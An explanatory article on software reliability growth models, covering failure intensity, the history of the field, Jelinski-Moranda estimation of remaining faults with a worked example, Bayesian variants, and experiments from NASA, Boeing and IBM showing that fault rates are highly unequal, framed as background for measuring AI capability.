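# Software reliability growth models and what they suggest about measuring AI capability

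## What is software reliability, and why must it be inferred?

Software reliability is the probability that a program will run without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. Since about 1970, engineers have tried to estimate it with software reliability growth models, which use statistics to infer a program's present and future failure rate from the failures testers see while programmers are still fixing it. Much of the early work came out of American defence and telephone projects, where managers could do little better than guess when a program was ready. Researchers who measure artificial intelligence now make a similar inference when they estimate a system's underlying ability from its test scores, so they can compare their methods with these earlier ones.

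### Mistakes, faults and failures

A warehouse uses a small program to print the average price of the items in each order, which it calculates by dividing their total price by the number of items. The programmer did not consider that a customer might cancel every item and leave an empty order. That oversight is a mistake, something a person did. The line of code that divides without first checking for zero is a fault, a defect that makes the program behave wrongly on some inputs. The fault can remain in the code for years, but a failure happens only when an empty order arrives and the program stops because it tries to divide by zero.

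Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, distinguishes a failure, which the user sees from outside the system, from the fault inside the system that causes it. Engineers may have identified the fault or only hypothesised it, since some faults, such as those that depend on timing, are hard to confirm. Early papers were less precise, and sometimes used one word for the mistake, the fault and the failure. Schneidewind (1972), in *An approach to software reliability prediction and quality control*, counted "troubles", and defined a trouble as a programmer's error that makes an algorithm give a wrong result on a correct input.

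The distinction between faults and failures matters because their counts do not match. Richards (1974), in *Computer Software*, a technical report for the US Navy, pointed out that many faults may never cause a failure that anyone notices, and that a single failure may come from several faults. Some reported failures come from the hardware or the operator instead. Richards therefore defined reliability in terms of failures and gave up on defining it as error-free performance. He also conceded that in practice "a software failure is what an operator says is a failure". The field's raw data therefore depend on human judgement, and two test teams with different standards could log different numbers of failures from the same program.

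### Why a deterministic program fails at unpredictable times

The warehouse program fails every time it is given the same empty order, and it does not wear out the way a bearing or a vacuum tube does. Many experts in the early 1970s therefore concluded that probability did not apply to software failures, as Schneidewind recalled in an interview printed in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019).

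Richards explains that software failures depend on the inputs rather than the passage of time, but the inputs arrive in a somewhat random order, so the failures do too. In the warehouse example, nobody knows when the next customer will cancel everything. Littlewood (2000) makes the same argument more carefully in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. He writes that a fault produces a failure deterministically, but we are uncertain when an input that triggers the fault will next occur, and this uncertainty alone makes probability necessary. Lyu adds that nobody knows where the faults lie in a complicated program, which is a further source of uncertainty.

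Software reliability has to be estimated using probability because only trivial programs can be tested on every input. Musa and Ackerman (1989) explain in *Quantifying Software Validation* that for other programs, the possible inputs outnumber any feasible set of tests by many orders of magnitude, and a difference of one bit can separate an input that works from one that does not. A program that reads just two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take more than half a million years.

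Reliability therefore depends on the program's environment as well as its code. If another warehouse runs identical code behind a website that deletes empty orders, the fault is still there but never causes a failure. Littlewood notes that the reliability of an operating system can differ greatly from one site to another. This is why the definition specifies an environment, and why engineers later drew up operational profiles, which list the operations users perform and the probability of each.

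### Reliability, failure intensity and mean time to failure

Suppose the warehouse program handles fifty orders in each hour it runs, and one order in 5,000 is empty. It will then fail 0.01 times an hour on average. This is its failure intensity, usually written λ, which is the expected number of failures per unit of running time at a given moment. Engineers often prefer larger units. According to *Experiences with Software Reliability Measurement* (1989), a Bell Laboratories paper, failures per thousand hours of execution was a common choice. In that unit, the warehouse program's failure intensity is 10.

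To get from failure intensity to reliability, cut the running time t into many short slices of length Δt. The chance of a failure in any one slice is about λΔt, so the chance of getting through it safely is about 1 − λΔt. Getting through the whole period means getting through every slice. If the slices are independent of one another, their probabilities multiply, and as the slices shrink the product approaches

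R(t) = exp(−λt)

where R(t) is the probability of running for time t without a failure. For ten hours at 0.01 failures an hour, λt is 0.1 and R is exp(−0.1), or about 0.90. For a hundred hours it is exp(−1), about 0.37.

The mean time to failure is the average running time until the next failure. When λ is constant, it equals 1/λ, here 100 hours. But the program has only a 37 per cent chance of running that long without failing, because a few very long runs pull the average up.

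The formula assumes that λ is constant. Musa and Ackerman give the example of software stored permanently in a computer terminal, where this is reasonable because nobody changes the code and people keep using it in the same way. The assumption is unreasonable during testing, when programmers are removing faults and a single value of λ holds at best from one repair to the next. The failure intensity should fall as faults are removed, and reliability growth models are designed to describe that fall.

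### What the tester cannot see

Lyu gives an example of the data such models use, a log of 24 failures over 70.7 hours. The first twelve failures took 25.2 hours and the last twelve took 45.5, so the program seems to be getting better. Its reliability at the end of the log is hard to judge, because the last gap between failures was 10.7 hours but the gap five failures earlier was only 2.0. Some of the difference presumably comes from repairs and some from luck, and we can't tell how much comes from each by looking at the list.

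Failure intensity is latent, meaning that nobody can observe it directly and it must be inferred from observations using a model. A tester sees individual failures at particular moments but never the underlying failure rate. The number of remaining faults is also latent, because nobody has found those faults yet. The field set out to infer these two quantities. Musa (1975), in *A theory of software reliability and its application*, proposed to estimate both the current mean time to failure and the number of errors remaining, and to revise the forecast of how much testing was left using only the running times between failures.

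The number of faults in a program does not determine its failure intensity. Suppose the warehouse program has a second fault, which only one order in five million will trigger. Fixing either fault halves the number of faults, but fixing the empty-order fault removes 99.9 per cent of the failure intensity, while fixing the rare one makes no difference that users would notice. To estimate reliability from a count of remaining faults, a modeller has to assume something about how much each fault contributes to the failure intensity, and can check that assumption only against the same sparse list of failure times.

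### Origins, 1967 to 1975

The mathematics came from hardware reliability engineering, which Cusick traces largely to the 1950s and the notorious unreliability of the vacuum tube. Schneidewind summarised the standard picture, in which equipment fails often at first while weak parts give out, then at a roughly constant rate, then more and more often as it wears. Software has no wear-out stage, and programmers keep changing it during the first stage. Lyu identifies a closer precursor, a model that Northrop Aircraft developed in 1956 for complex systems still undergoing engineering changes. Northrop used it to work out how reliable a system was, how quickly it was improving, and how reliable it would be when development ended, which are much the same questions software engineers would later ask.

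Historians of the field generally credit G. R. Hudson with the first software reliability model, which he described in a 1967 memo at the System Development Corporation. Hudson used a birth-death process, in which the number of faults rises by one when a programmer introduces a fault and drops by one when a programmer removes one. The memo did not appear in the open literature, and there was little similar work at the time. Cusick searched the 361-page 1968 edition of the Rome Air Development Center's reliability handbook, a standard reference for military systems, and did not find the word "software".

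In October 1968 the NATO Science Committee brought more than fifty specialists to Garmisch, Germany, for a conference on "software engineering", a phrase the organisers chose to be provocative. The conference report, *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), records two opposed views of what testing can establish.

One is in a working paper by A. I. Llewelyn and R. F. Wickens on how large buyers such as the British government might test the software that manufacturers sold them. They complained that most customers accepted it without any test. They saw two ways to find out whether a product met its specification: analyse it in detail, or "measure its performance experimentally", with as many experiments as the desired degree of confidence required. They estimated that a scheme on these lines would take 75 man-months of work and about £25,000 for a typical operating system with its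 languages and packages, and suggested that a buyer hold back part of the price until the software passed. But they had no unit of measurement, and admitted that useful general measures of software performance were hard to find. Their scheme did not estimate how often the product would fail, and their suggested pass mark for one stage was that all the required features and perhaps 70 per cent of the desired ones should work.

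The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra disagreed, telling the meeting, "I am convinced that the quality of the product can never be established afterwards." He argued that a program's structure determined whether anyone could guarantee it was correct, so designers had to build the case for its correctness as they designed it. He cited an operating system he had helped build, whose structure limited the states the machine could be in when it received an interrupt (a signal for the processor to pause its current task). There were few enough that his team could test them all.

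The two sides were partly answering different questions. Dijkstra wanted to know whether a program was correct, and no number of successful runs can show that for a program too large to test exhaustively. A buyer can accept an incorrect program if it fails rarely enough. The reliability modellers took the buyer's view and asked how often faults would cause trouble rather than whether they existed, which made the problem statistical. Their approach did not refute Dijkstra, because measuring failures at the end of a project does not by itself improve the product.

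Several people published the first models soon afterwards. Zygmund Jelinski and Paul Moranda developed theirs around 1971 for the Navy Tactical Data System, a shipboard computer system that tracked targets. They assumed that the failure rate was proportional to the number of faults still in the program. Martin Shooman and Schneidewind were working independently on the same problem. The models got a cool reception, and Schneidewind told Cusick that contractors used to say "our software does not fail".

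A lack of usable data was a bigger obstacle than doubt. According to The Shape of Code's *1970s the founding decade of software reliability research* (2024), researchers in the 1970s tended to collect whatever was easy to measure. In industry this meant error reports from finished projects, and in universities it meant student exercises. These records seldom showed when a test started or how long the program ran before it failed. Schneidewind had only ten intervals between troubles to work with for one program on one ship. He wrote that the difficulty was "more one of uncovering any usable data" than of choosing the right level of detail.

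The missing running times mattered a great deal. According to Lyu, every model before 1975 measured time by the calendar. Suppose a program has a steady failure intensity of 0.5 an hour, and testers run it for 10 hours one week and 40 the next. They will see about 5 failures in the first week and about 20 in the second, so the program will seem four times worse when failures are plotted by week, even though it hasn't changed. Shooman had tried to correct for this kind of distortion by relating a parameter of his model to changes in staffing during a project, and found that the best formula depended on the project. Schneidewind found that the best-fitting distribution also varied between projects.

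In his 1975 paper, John Musa, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, proposed measuring execution time, the processor time a program has run, instead of calendar time. He did so because a program receives new inputs only while it is running. As Musa and Ackerman later wrote, "a piece of software that is never executed never fails". Lyu reports that the change simplified the models and improved their predictions, citing three studies, one of which Musa co-wrote. In *Software Reliability Modeling*, a paper for a NASA workshop, Musa said that the execution-time model had by then been tested on more than 20 software systems. Many later models still used calendar time, often because nobody had recorded anything better.

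Musa and Ackerman acknowledge that execution time depends on the machine. If a program is moved to a processor that is twice as fast and kept equally busy, it will get through twice as many inputs in an hour and fail about twice as often per hour, even though its faults are the same. Managers also can't plan a release in processor hours, so Musa's theory had a second part, which used the staff and computer time available to a project to convert the remaining execution time into a calendar date.

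## How does the Jelinski-Moranda model estimate undiscovered faults?

Jelinski and Moranda's 1972 model estimates how many faults remain in a program from how quickly the gaps between failures lengthen. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, call it possibly the earliest reliability growth model for software and note that Musa's execution-time model builds on it. Salganik (2000) reports in *Using Time and Stochastic Models for Software Reliability Forecasting and Analysis* that engineers used the Jelinski-Moranda model on some modules of the Apollo software. The model has two unknowns, one of which is very hard to estimate.

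### The assumptions

Jelinski and Moranda assumed that a program enters testing with N faults and that every fault has the same failure rate φ. In any short running time Δt, each remaining fault has a chance φΔt of causing a failure, however long it has gone unnoticed. They also assumed that faults act independently, and that when one causes a failure, a programmer removes it immediately and completely without introducing another. Salganik adds the requirement that testers run the program under conditions close to those of real use.

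Before the first failure all N faults are present, so the failure intensity is Nφ. By the time testers are waiting for failure number i, programmers have removed i − 1 faults and N − i + 1 remain. The failure intensity is then

λ_i = φ(N − i + 1)

With six faults and a φ of 0.015 an hour, the failure intensity starts at 0.09 an hour and drops by 0.015 with each repair, reaching zero after the sixth.

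The size of these steps relative to the starting level gives information about N. If the program has thousands of faults, removing five hardly changes the failure intensity, so later gaps should be about as long as earlier ones. If it has only six faults, the sixth gap should on average be six times as long as the first. Gaps that lengthen quickly therefore suggest programmers have already removed a large share of the faults.

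But individual gaps vary widely by chance. Under these assumptions, one gap in twenty is shorter than about a twentieth of its average length, and one in twenty is longer than three times its average. Variation this large can easily obscure a sixfold trend.

### From gaps to an estimate

The usual way to estimate N and φ is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that would have made the observed gaps most probable. Between two repairs the failure intensity is constant, so the chance of running for t_i hours without failing is exp(−λ_i t_i). The probability density of a failure at the end of that gap is λ_i exp(−λ_i t_i). The gaps are independent, so the likelihood of all n of them is the product of n such terms:

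L(N, φ) = ∏ φ(N − i + 1) exp[−φ(N − i + 1)t_i], for i = 1 to n

It is easier to maximise the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log L = n log φ + Σ log(N − i + 1) − φ Σ (N − i + 1)t_i

Suppose for a moment that we know N. Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives

φ = n / Σ (N − i + 1)t_i

The sum in the denominator counts fault-hours, so three faults present for ten hours contribute thirty. The estimate of φ is therefore the number of failures per fault-hour, just as an accident rate might be measured in accidents per vehicle-mile.

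Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, and substituting this value of φ, gives an equation for N alone:

Σ 1/(N − i + 1) = n Σ t_i / Σ (N − i + 1)t_i

No formula solves this equation directly, but a computer can search for the answer. Since N has to be a whole number, we can also try N = n, n + 1, n + 2 and so on, and keep the value with the largest score

N(N − 1)…(N − n + 1) / [Σ (N − i + 1)t_i]^n

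which is the likelihood with the best φ for each N already inserted, apart from a constant factor.

### A worked example

Suppose a program's first five gaps are 10, 12, 20, 25 and 30 hours, 97 hours in all. If it began with six faults, the number of fault-hours is

6×10 + 5×12 + 4×20 + 3×25 + 2×30 = 335

and φ is 5/335, or about 0.0149 an hour. The left side of the equation for N is 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2, or 1.450, and the right side is 5×97/335, or 1.448. They almost match, so the solution lies just above 6, and 6 is the best whole number. One fault remains, and the estimated mean time to the next failure is 1/0.0149, or 67 hours.

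Repeating the calculation for other values of N shows that the data favour this answer only slightly. In the table, support is the likelihood as a percentage of its value at N = 6.

| Initial faults N | Faults left | Fault-hours | φ per hour | Support | Mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 238 | 0.0210 | 92% | never fails |
| 6 | 1 | 335 | 0.0149 | 100% | 67 hours |
| 7 | 2 | 432 | 0.0116 | 98% | 43 hours |
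| 10 | 5 | 723 | 0.0069 | 90% | 29 hours |
| 20 | 15 | 1,693 | 0.0030 | 78% | 23 hours |
| infinite | infinite | infinite | 0 | 68% | 19 hours |

The last row describes the limit in which N grows and φ shrinks while their product stays at 5/97, or about 0.05 failures an hour. In this limit, repairs no longer lower the failure rate. The data support even this extreme case two-thirds as strongly as the best estimate.

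If the first four gaps stay the same but the fifth is 50 hours, the best estimate of N is 5. This implies that the program has no faults left after five failures and will never fail again. But an N of 6 has 92 per cent as much support, and would put the next failure about 75 hours away. If there were six faults, with φ at its best estimate for that case, a fifth gap of 50 hours or more would happen about a quarter of the time. The best estimate of N is 5 for any fifth gap longer than about 40 hours.

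A fifth gap of 15 hours moves the best estimate to 9, with 10 almost exactly as good, while a fifth gap of 3 hours makes the estimate infinite. One gap can therefore change the estimated number of remaining faults from none to infinitely many.

### When the estimate is infinite

Littlewood and Verrall worked out in 1981 exactly when the estimate of N is finite, a result that Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models*, sets out. The condition is

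Σ (i − 1)t_i / Σ t_i > (n − 1)/2

The left side is the number of faults that programmers had already removed, averaged over all the hours of testing. The right side is what that average would be if every gap were the same length. The left side is larger only if the program spent more of its running time in the later gaps than it would have if the gaps were equal. This is equivalent to saying that a straight line fitted to the gaps, in order, slopes upwards.

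In the example, the right side is 2. The left side is 2.80 when the fifth gap is 50 hours, 2.55 at 30 hours, 2.28 at 15 hours and 1.99 at 3 hours. The estimate is finite only if the fifth gap is longer than 3.5 hours.

Littlewood and Verrall recommended checking the condition before fitting the model, because a reliability growth model gives meaningless results when reliability isn't growing. But a failed check does not show that the program has stopped improving. Littlewood and Sofer point out that even gaps simulated from the model, with a finite N, will sometimes fail it.

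The estimate is often infinite early in the testing of a large program. Spreij (1985), in *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model*, calculated that this happens about half the time when the number of failures is small compared with N. The first few repairs barely alter the failure intensity, so the gaps between failures have almost no real trend, and the fitted line is about as likely to slope down as up.

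### Why N and φ are hard to separate

For a while, a program with many faults that each rarely cause failures can behave much like one with fewer faults that cause failures more often. As N rises from 5 to infinity in the table, the estimated initial failure intensity Nφ falls only from 0.105 to 0.052 an hour. The data are useful for estimating the product of N and φ, but much less useful for estimating either separately.

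Littlewood and Sofer explain this with a graph of failure intensity against the number of failures so far. The model gives a straight line that starts at Nφ on the vertical axis, falls by φ with each failure, and reaches zero when programmers have removed all N faults. Test data come from the part of the line near the vertical axis, so Nφ is fairly easy to estimate. To find N, we have to extend the line until it reaches zero, and a small error in its slope moves that point a long way.

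Longer testing improves the estimate slowly, because each fault found and removed lengthens the expected wait for the next failure. For a program with 100 faults, the expected time to find the first 50 is 0.69/φ hours, and the expected time to find the other 50 is 4.5/φ hours. The last fault alone accounts for nearly a fifth of the total expected time. The estimate of N becomes secure only once testers have found most of the faults, when few remain undiscovered.

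The usual justification for maximum likelihood also fails here. It relies on estimates approaching the truth as observations accumulate, with errors that come to follow a bell curve, from which a statistician can calculate a margin of error. This requires that the number of observations can keep growing, but a tester can never see more than N failures. *On the Software Reliability Models of Jelinski-Moranda and Littlewood* (Joe and Reid, 1985) restates the model in a way that makes this limit clear. Each fault has its own waiting time before it causes a failure, and the tester has to estimate N, the total number of waiting times, from only the n shortest.

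Finkelstein, Tucker and Veeh proved in *Confidence Intervals for N in the Exponential Order Statistics Problem* that if testing continues forever, the estimate of N becomes exactly right, simply because testers eventually find every fault. The estimate of φ settles at N divided by the sum of the N waiting times, which still depends on chance, and no faults remain to provide more data. The Goel-Okumoto model, a close relative, treats failures as a random process whose rate declines with time. *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001) shows that its estimates also need not approach the true values, however long the test lasts.

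van Pul (1992), in *Asymptotic Properties of a Class of Statistical Models in Software Reliability*, rebuilt the large-sample theory by imagining a series of programs with more and more faults, each tested for the same length of time. Along that series the estimate of N approaches the truth in proportion, and its errors do follow a bell curve. This gives some justification for margins of error when a program has many faults and testers have found a fair share of them. Unfortunately those are facts about N, which a tester would need to know already.

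### Estimates from real projects

Forman and Singpurwalla were among the first to examine these estimates closely. In *An Empirical Stopping Rule for Debugging and Testing Computer Software* (1977), they proposed a way to estimate the model's parameters and a rule for deciding when to stop debugging. According to Littlewood and Sofer, Forman and Singpurwalla found that the estimate of N can be trusted only near the end of debugging, when programmers have removed almost all the faults. Littlewood and Sofer observe that this is little help because testers would not know they were near the end. An estimate close to the number of failures already seen doesn't prove that they are, since such estimates also occur much earlier.

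Joe and Reid also studied how often the likelihood is highest at one of the two extreme values of N, the number of faults already found or infinity, and found that this has a substantial probability. They suggested reporting a range of well-supported values, and taking the harmonic mean of its ends if a single number was needed. This always gives a finite answer, because the harmonic mean of 5 and infinity, for example, is 10. In all four versions of the worked example, every N from 5 upwards has at least 43 per cent of the maximum support. With any cut-off below that, the range runs from 5 to infinity and the single number is 10, whether the fifth gap was 50 hours or 3. Five failures therefore contain very little information about N, even though the maximum likelihood estimate looks precise.

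The estimates show the same swings on real data. Musa published failure times from a series of projects, and Littlewood and Sofer refitted the model to several of them after every failure. For one program, System 3, the estimate of N after the eleventh failure was 55. After the next three failures it was infinite, then 22, then 15. From the twenty-fifth failure onwards it always equalled the number of faults already removed, which implied that none remained, but the program failed another thirteen times. For System 5, the estimate stayed infinite for the first 150 failures.

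Spreij found much the same in data from an automation project at the Dutch national aerospace laboratory. The estimate was 123 faults after 10 failures, 16 after 14 and 111 after 20. It then settled somewhat, at 39 after 30 failures and 47 after 40. Spreij also calculated upper limits, meant to exceed the true N at least 95 per cent of the time if the model is right. After 14 failures the limit was 60, a much better guide than the estimate of 16, which proved too low within the next few failures. After 10 and after 20 failures the limit was infinite or too large to be useful.

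Recording more failures does not always make the estimate of N precise. Finkelstein and colleagues calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals for N from 16 of Musa's data sets, using a method that does not rely on large-sample theory. Four of the intervals had no upper limit. One of these came from a program with 375 recorded failures, for which the best estimate was 2,535 faults and the lower limit was 814. For System 3, with only 38 failures, the interval was 38 to 45. The precision depends on what share of the faults testing has found, and 375 failures may be a small share. Even the narrow intervals are valid only if the model's assumptions hold.

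Supporters of the model argued that managers want to know how many faults remain. Littlewood and Sofer replied that there was no point debating how useful this number was when nobody could estimate it, and that reliability was what mattered anyway. The worked example partly supports them, because the mean time to the next failure is between 19 and 29 hours for every N from 10 to infinity. An engineer could therefore give a useful forecast while knowing almost nothing about N. The forecast becomes unstable only when the estimate of N is close to the number of faults already found, but Littlewood and Sofer found that this happened often with real data and that the resulting forecasts were too optimistic.

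### Bayesian versions

Bayesian statisticians start with a probability distribution for the unknown quantities, called a prior, and update it with the data. This gives probabilities for many values of N, the total number of faults, instead of a single estimate, which may imply that no faults remain or that infinitely many do.

Langberg and Singpurwalla proposed several versions in 1981, which Abdel-Ghaly describes. In the simplest, the engineer treats φ as known and gives N a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with mean μ. After a total running time T, the number of remaining faults also has a Poisson distribution, with mean μ exp(−φT). This mean depends only on the prior, the assumed φ and the running time, not on the number of failures seen so far. An engineer who expected 10 faults, with a φ of 0.015 an hour, would expect 2.3 to remain after 97 hours whether testers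 had found 5 or 15.

Littlewood and Sofer put priors on φ and on the initial failure intensity Nφ, because the data can pin down Nφ reasonably well. This changes the model slightly, since Nφ no longer has to be a whole multiple of φ. Each repair still lowers the failure intensity by φ, and once φ or less remains, the next repair makes the program perfect. They used flat priors, which favour no value over another, and derived formulas for the chance that the program is already perfect and for the number of faults remaining. This version has no finite mean time to failure, because the program always has some chance of never failing again.

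The maximum likelihood estimate had repeatedly implied that System 3 was perfect, whereas the Bayesian version put the probability of perfection between 20 and 62 per cent. The Bayesian version's forecasts were better than the original model's on every data set that Littlewood and Sofer analysed, but they were still too optimistic. After the eightieth failure of another program, System 40, the Bayesian version gave a 94 per cent probability that the program was perfect, but it failed again after 52 hours of execution.

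Priors also can't make up for data that contain little information about N, because the estimate then mostly reflects the prior. The worked example with a fifth gap of 30 hours shows this, using a common uninformative prior for φ, proportional to 1/φ. An analyst who thinks every N from 5 to 20 is equally likely expects 12.5 faults before looking at the gaps and about 12.2 afterwards. One who allows every N from 5 to 100 expects 52.5 before and about 51 afterwards.

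Later researchers disagreed about how much a better estimation method could help. Raftery's *Inference and Prediction for a General Order Statistic Model* offered Bayesian procedures that avoid the difficulties of maximum likelihood, but found from three software data sets that the exponential model could still be rather optimistic. A Bell Laboratories memorandum, *Estimating the number of faults in a software program using an exponential model* (1987), compared maximum likelihood with a simple Bayesian estimator and the jackknife, which corrects an estimate by recalculating it with parts of the data left out. It concluded that the bias and the failed estimates probably came from the model itself, though it could not prove this.

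Littlewood and Sofer blamed the assumption that every fault has the same rate. If testers tend to find the most troublesome faults first, early repairs improve the program more than later ones, and a straight line fitted to the whole test will be too low at the end. Statisticians are still developing versions without that assumption. *Size biased Multinomial Modelling of detection data in Software testing* (2024) gives each fault its own unobserved size, and defines reliability as the probability that the total size of the remaining faults is below a chosen limit. The paper describes its prior for the expected size of a fault as non-informative, but the prior is fairly informative, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of only about 14.

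## What did later models assume about faults, and what did experiments show?

Jelinski and Moranda assumed that every fault in a program causes failures at the same rate. This is hard to check in an ordinary project because programmers remove each fault after its first failure, leaving only one waiting time per fault. To measure a fault's rate, somebody has to put the fault back and wait for it to cause another failure. Researchers at Boeing did this for NASA in the early 1980s and found that the rates of faults in the same program could differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

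### Running the same test fifty times

Nagel and Skrivan (1982) reported the first of these experiments in *Software reliability*. Two programmers each wrote solutions to the same three problems, producing six programs to test. One problem was a missile-tracking simulation and another involved calculations about satellites.

In *Software Reliability*, Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984) describe the procedure, which they used again in a second study. Each program first had to pass a few fixed test cases. A computer then fed it random inputs and compared its answers with those of an older program that people had used for some time. When the answers differed, the researchers recorded the fault responsible and the number of inputs processed since the previous failure, then fixed the fault and continued. A run ended when it reached a limit on the number of inputs or met a fault that would have taken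 too much work to fix.

They then restored all the original faults and started again with new random inputs, until they had fifty runs of each program. The same faults appeared after different numbers of inputs and in different orders. The researchers estimated each fault's rate by dividing the number of runs in which it appeared by the total number of inputs the program processed while that fault was present. Since they counted inputs rather than hours, their equivalent of failure intensity is the probability that the next input will cause a failure.

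The results largely supported Jelinski and Moranda's assumption that each input has a constant chance of causing a failure until the next repair. The number of inputs between failures very nearly followed an exponential distribution, as that assumption implies. The fit was poor only for the longest gaps, which were rarer than an exponential distribution implies. But the rates at which individual faults caused failures varied widely, a finding that "invalidates many of the popular software reliability models" of the time, according to the abstract of Nagel and Skrivan's report.

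Program A1, a junior programmer's version of the missile-tracking simulation, shows how wrong the equal-rate assumption can be. Butler and Finelli reprint its results in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. As the researchers removed faults, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.11, 0.0026, 0.0021, 0.0012 and finally 0.00077. Nagel and colleagues later found errors in the original table and recalculated the last figure as 0.00061, which hardly changes the pattern.

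Over the fifty runs, ten different faults appeared in A1. Removing five of them reduced the failure probability by a factor of more than a thousand, whereas it would only have halved if all ten faults had the same rate. By the recalculated figures, the most common fault affected 82 per cent of inputs, and each of the two rarest affected about one input in 58,000.

Nagel and Skrivan also found that when they plotted the logarithm of the failure probability against the number of faults removed, the points for each program lay close to a straight line. A perfectly straight line would mean that each repair divides the failure probability by the same factor. For A1, Butler and Finelli's fitted line implies a factor of about four. The actual factors ranged from 41 for the second repair to 1.2 for the third, so the line describes the overall trend much better than any one repair.

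### Three replications

Researchers rarely repeat software engineering experiments, but Shape of Code's *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* lists three replications of this one. Nagel and colleagues did the first themselves, in 1984. They added three programmers, one with more than 20 years' experience, and six programs, two of them in assembly language, which is close to the machine's instructions. They also reran two of the original programs with a different mix of inputs.

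The fault rates varied at least as widely as before. One assembly-language program had a fault that got the sign of an angle wrong on nearly half of all inputs. Another fault in the same program produced a wrong answer for some inputs with three identical longitudes, and appeared only once in about 250,000 inputs. A rate based on a single failure is very rough, but even if it were off by a factor of ten, the two rates would still differ by a factor of more than ten thousand.

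The near-straight lines appeared again. Their slopes imply that a repair typically divided the failure probability by between 1.6 and 4.5, except on two problems so easy that the programs had few faults to find. The range was similar across programmers and languages. Experience mainly affected how often a program failed before any repairs. The veteran's version of the missile-tracking program initially failed on 0.13 per cent of inputs, and the junior programmer's on 98 per cent. With so few programmers, however, the study could not separate experience from individual skill, and it described its conclusions as very tentative.

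Changing the inputs greatly changed how often some faults appeared. In the satellite problem, the original tests used locations spread evenly across the globe, and the new ones used more locations near the equator. One fault that had affected about 1 per cent of inputs did not appear in the new runs. The failure probability of the whole program changed less, because some faults became more common as others became rarer.

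The straight-line pattern was regular, but it did not forecast failure rates reliably. Nagel and colleagues extended each line by one repair and compared this forecast with the failure rate they later observed. The forecast fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval for the observed rate only 53 per cent of the time. In one program the failure probability was about 30 times lower than the forecast, because the fourth repair had removed the last common fault, leaving only rare ones.

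The other two replications came from the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina, whose programmers wrote three versions of a radar-tracking program. The first report, *An experiment in software reliability*, also found unequal rates and an approximate straight line, as Nagel and Skrivan had. For the second, Dunham and Lauterbach (1988, *An Experiment in Software Reliability*) automated the procedure and made 100 runs of each program. While checking the earlier results, they found that programmers had "fixed" three faults that did not exist.

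Dunham and Lauterbach also tested the equal-rate assumption formally. If it had been true, their test statistic would have averaged about 11 for one program and 16 for another, but the actual values were 6,975 and 7,782. The remaining program had only one fault, so it had no rates to compare. Faults also tended to appear in much the same order on every run. In the program with 12 faults, the faults removed at any point could have formed 4,095 different combinations, but only 45 occurred.

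They also found by accident that faults can interact. They took one pair of faults and ran about 1.7 million random inputs through three versions of the program, one with both faults and two with a single fault each. The first fault alone caused 1,607 failures and the second alone caused 1,502. Many of these failures were on the same inputs, so the version with both faults would have failed 1,975 times if the faults had acted independently. It failed 5,021 times, nearly always on inputs that caused no failure with either fault alone. On another 1,122 inputs, each fault alone caused a failure but the two together did not.

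Repairing one of these faults therefore changes the rate at which the other causes failures, and almost no reliability growth model allows for this. Dunham and Lauterbach did not know how common such pairs are. They suspected that forecasts might improve if modellers looked inside programs more and relied less on failure times.

### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

All these programs were fairly small. Nagel and colleagues had mostly chosen problems that were hard enough to cause mistakes but wouldn't take weeks to program. But data that Edward Adams of IBM published in 1984 showed that faults in commercial software also had very unequal rates.

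Adams used a large database of problem reports to estimate how often faults in nine IBM products caused failures, and sorted the faults into eight classes by rate. Littlewood reprints the results. In every product, about a third of the faults were in the rarest class, where each fault would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Rates this low can be estimated because many customers use the same product. If 5,000 customers run it, one of them will encounter a given fault of this kind about once a year.

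The next table shows the figures for the first of the nine products. The last column is calculated from the other two, and gives the share of the product's failures that each class would cause if nobody repaired anything.

| Average time for one fault to cause a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
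| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42.5% |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the faults cause about two-thirds of the failures, while the 63 per cent that show up least often cause only 2.4 per cent of them. Here too, a count of remaining faults would be a poor measure of reliability.

The table also shows the error in assuming that every fault has the same rate. If customers use this product for a combined 10,000 months, and programmers repair each fault perfectly when it first causes a failure, the programmers will have found only about half the faults. The failure intensity will still have dropped to 2.3 per cent of its initial value, because the faults they found include nearly all the common ones. In a product with the same number of faults and the same initial failure intensity, but with equal rates,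 they would have found 99.98 per cent of the faults, and the failure intensity would be about 130 times lower than the real product's. An engineer would refit the model long before then, but each fit would tend to be too optimistic, an error that Littlewood and Sofer blamed on the equal-rate assumption.

### How other models describe faults

Modellers had begun questioning Jelinski and Moranda's assumptions before these experiments. Bev Littlewood and John Verrall published an alternative model in 1973, Amrit Goel and Kazuhira Okumoto published another in 1979, and two more followed in 1983 and 1984. Only some of these models dropped the assumption that every fault has the same rate.

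The Goel-Okumoto model is the closest to the original. As Karanta (2006), in *Methods and problems of software reliability estimation*, explains, it assumes that the expected number of failures in a short period is proportional to the expected number of undetected faults. If a is the expected total number of faults and m(t) is the expected number of failures by time t, the failure intensity is

dm/dt = b[a − m(t)]

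where b is the rate for each fault. Solving this equation, with no failures at time zero, gives

m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt))

The curve rises quickly at first and then levels off at a. The failure intensity is ab exp(−bt), which falls smoothly with time instead of dropping at each repair. The model assumes a finite number of faults but treats that number as random. When a is 100, the program will usually have between 80 and 120 faults. Each fault has the same rate b, so the results from NASA and IBM are evidence against this model as much as against Jelinski and Moranda's.

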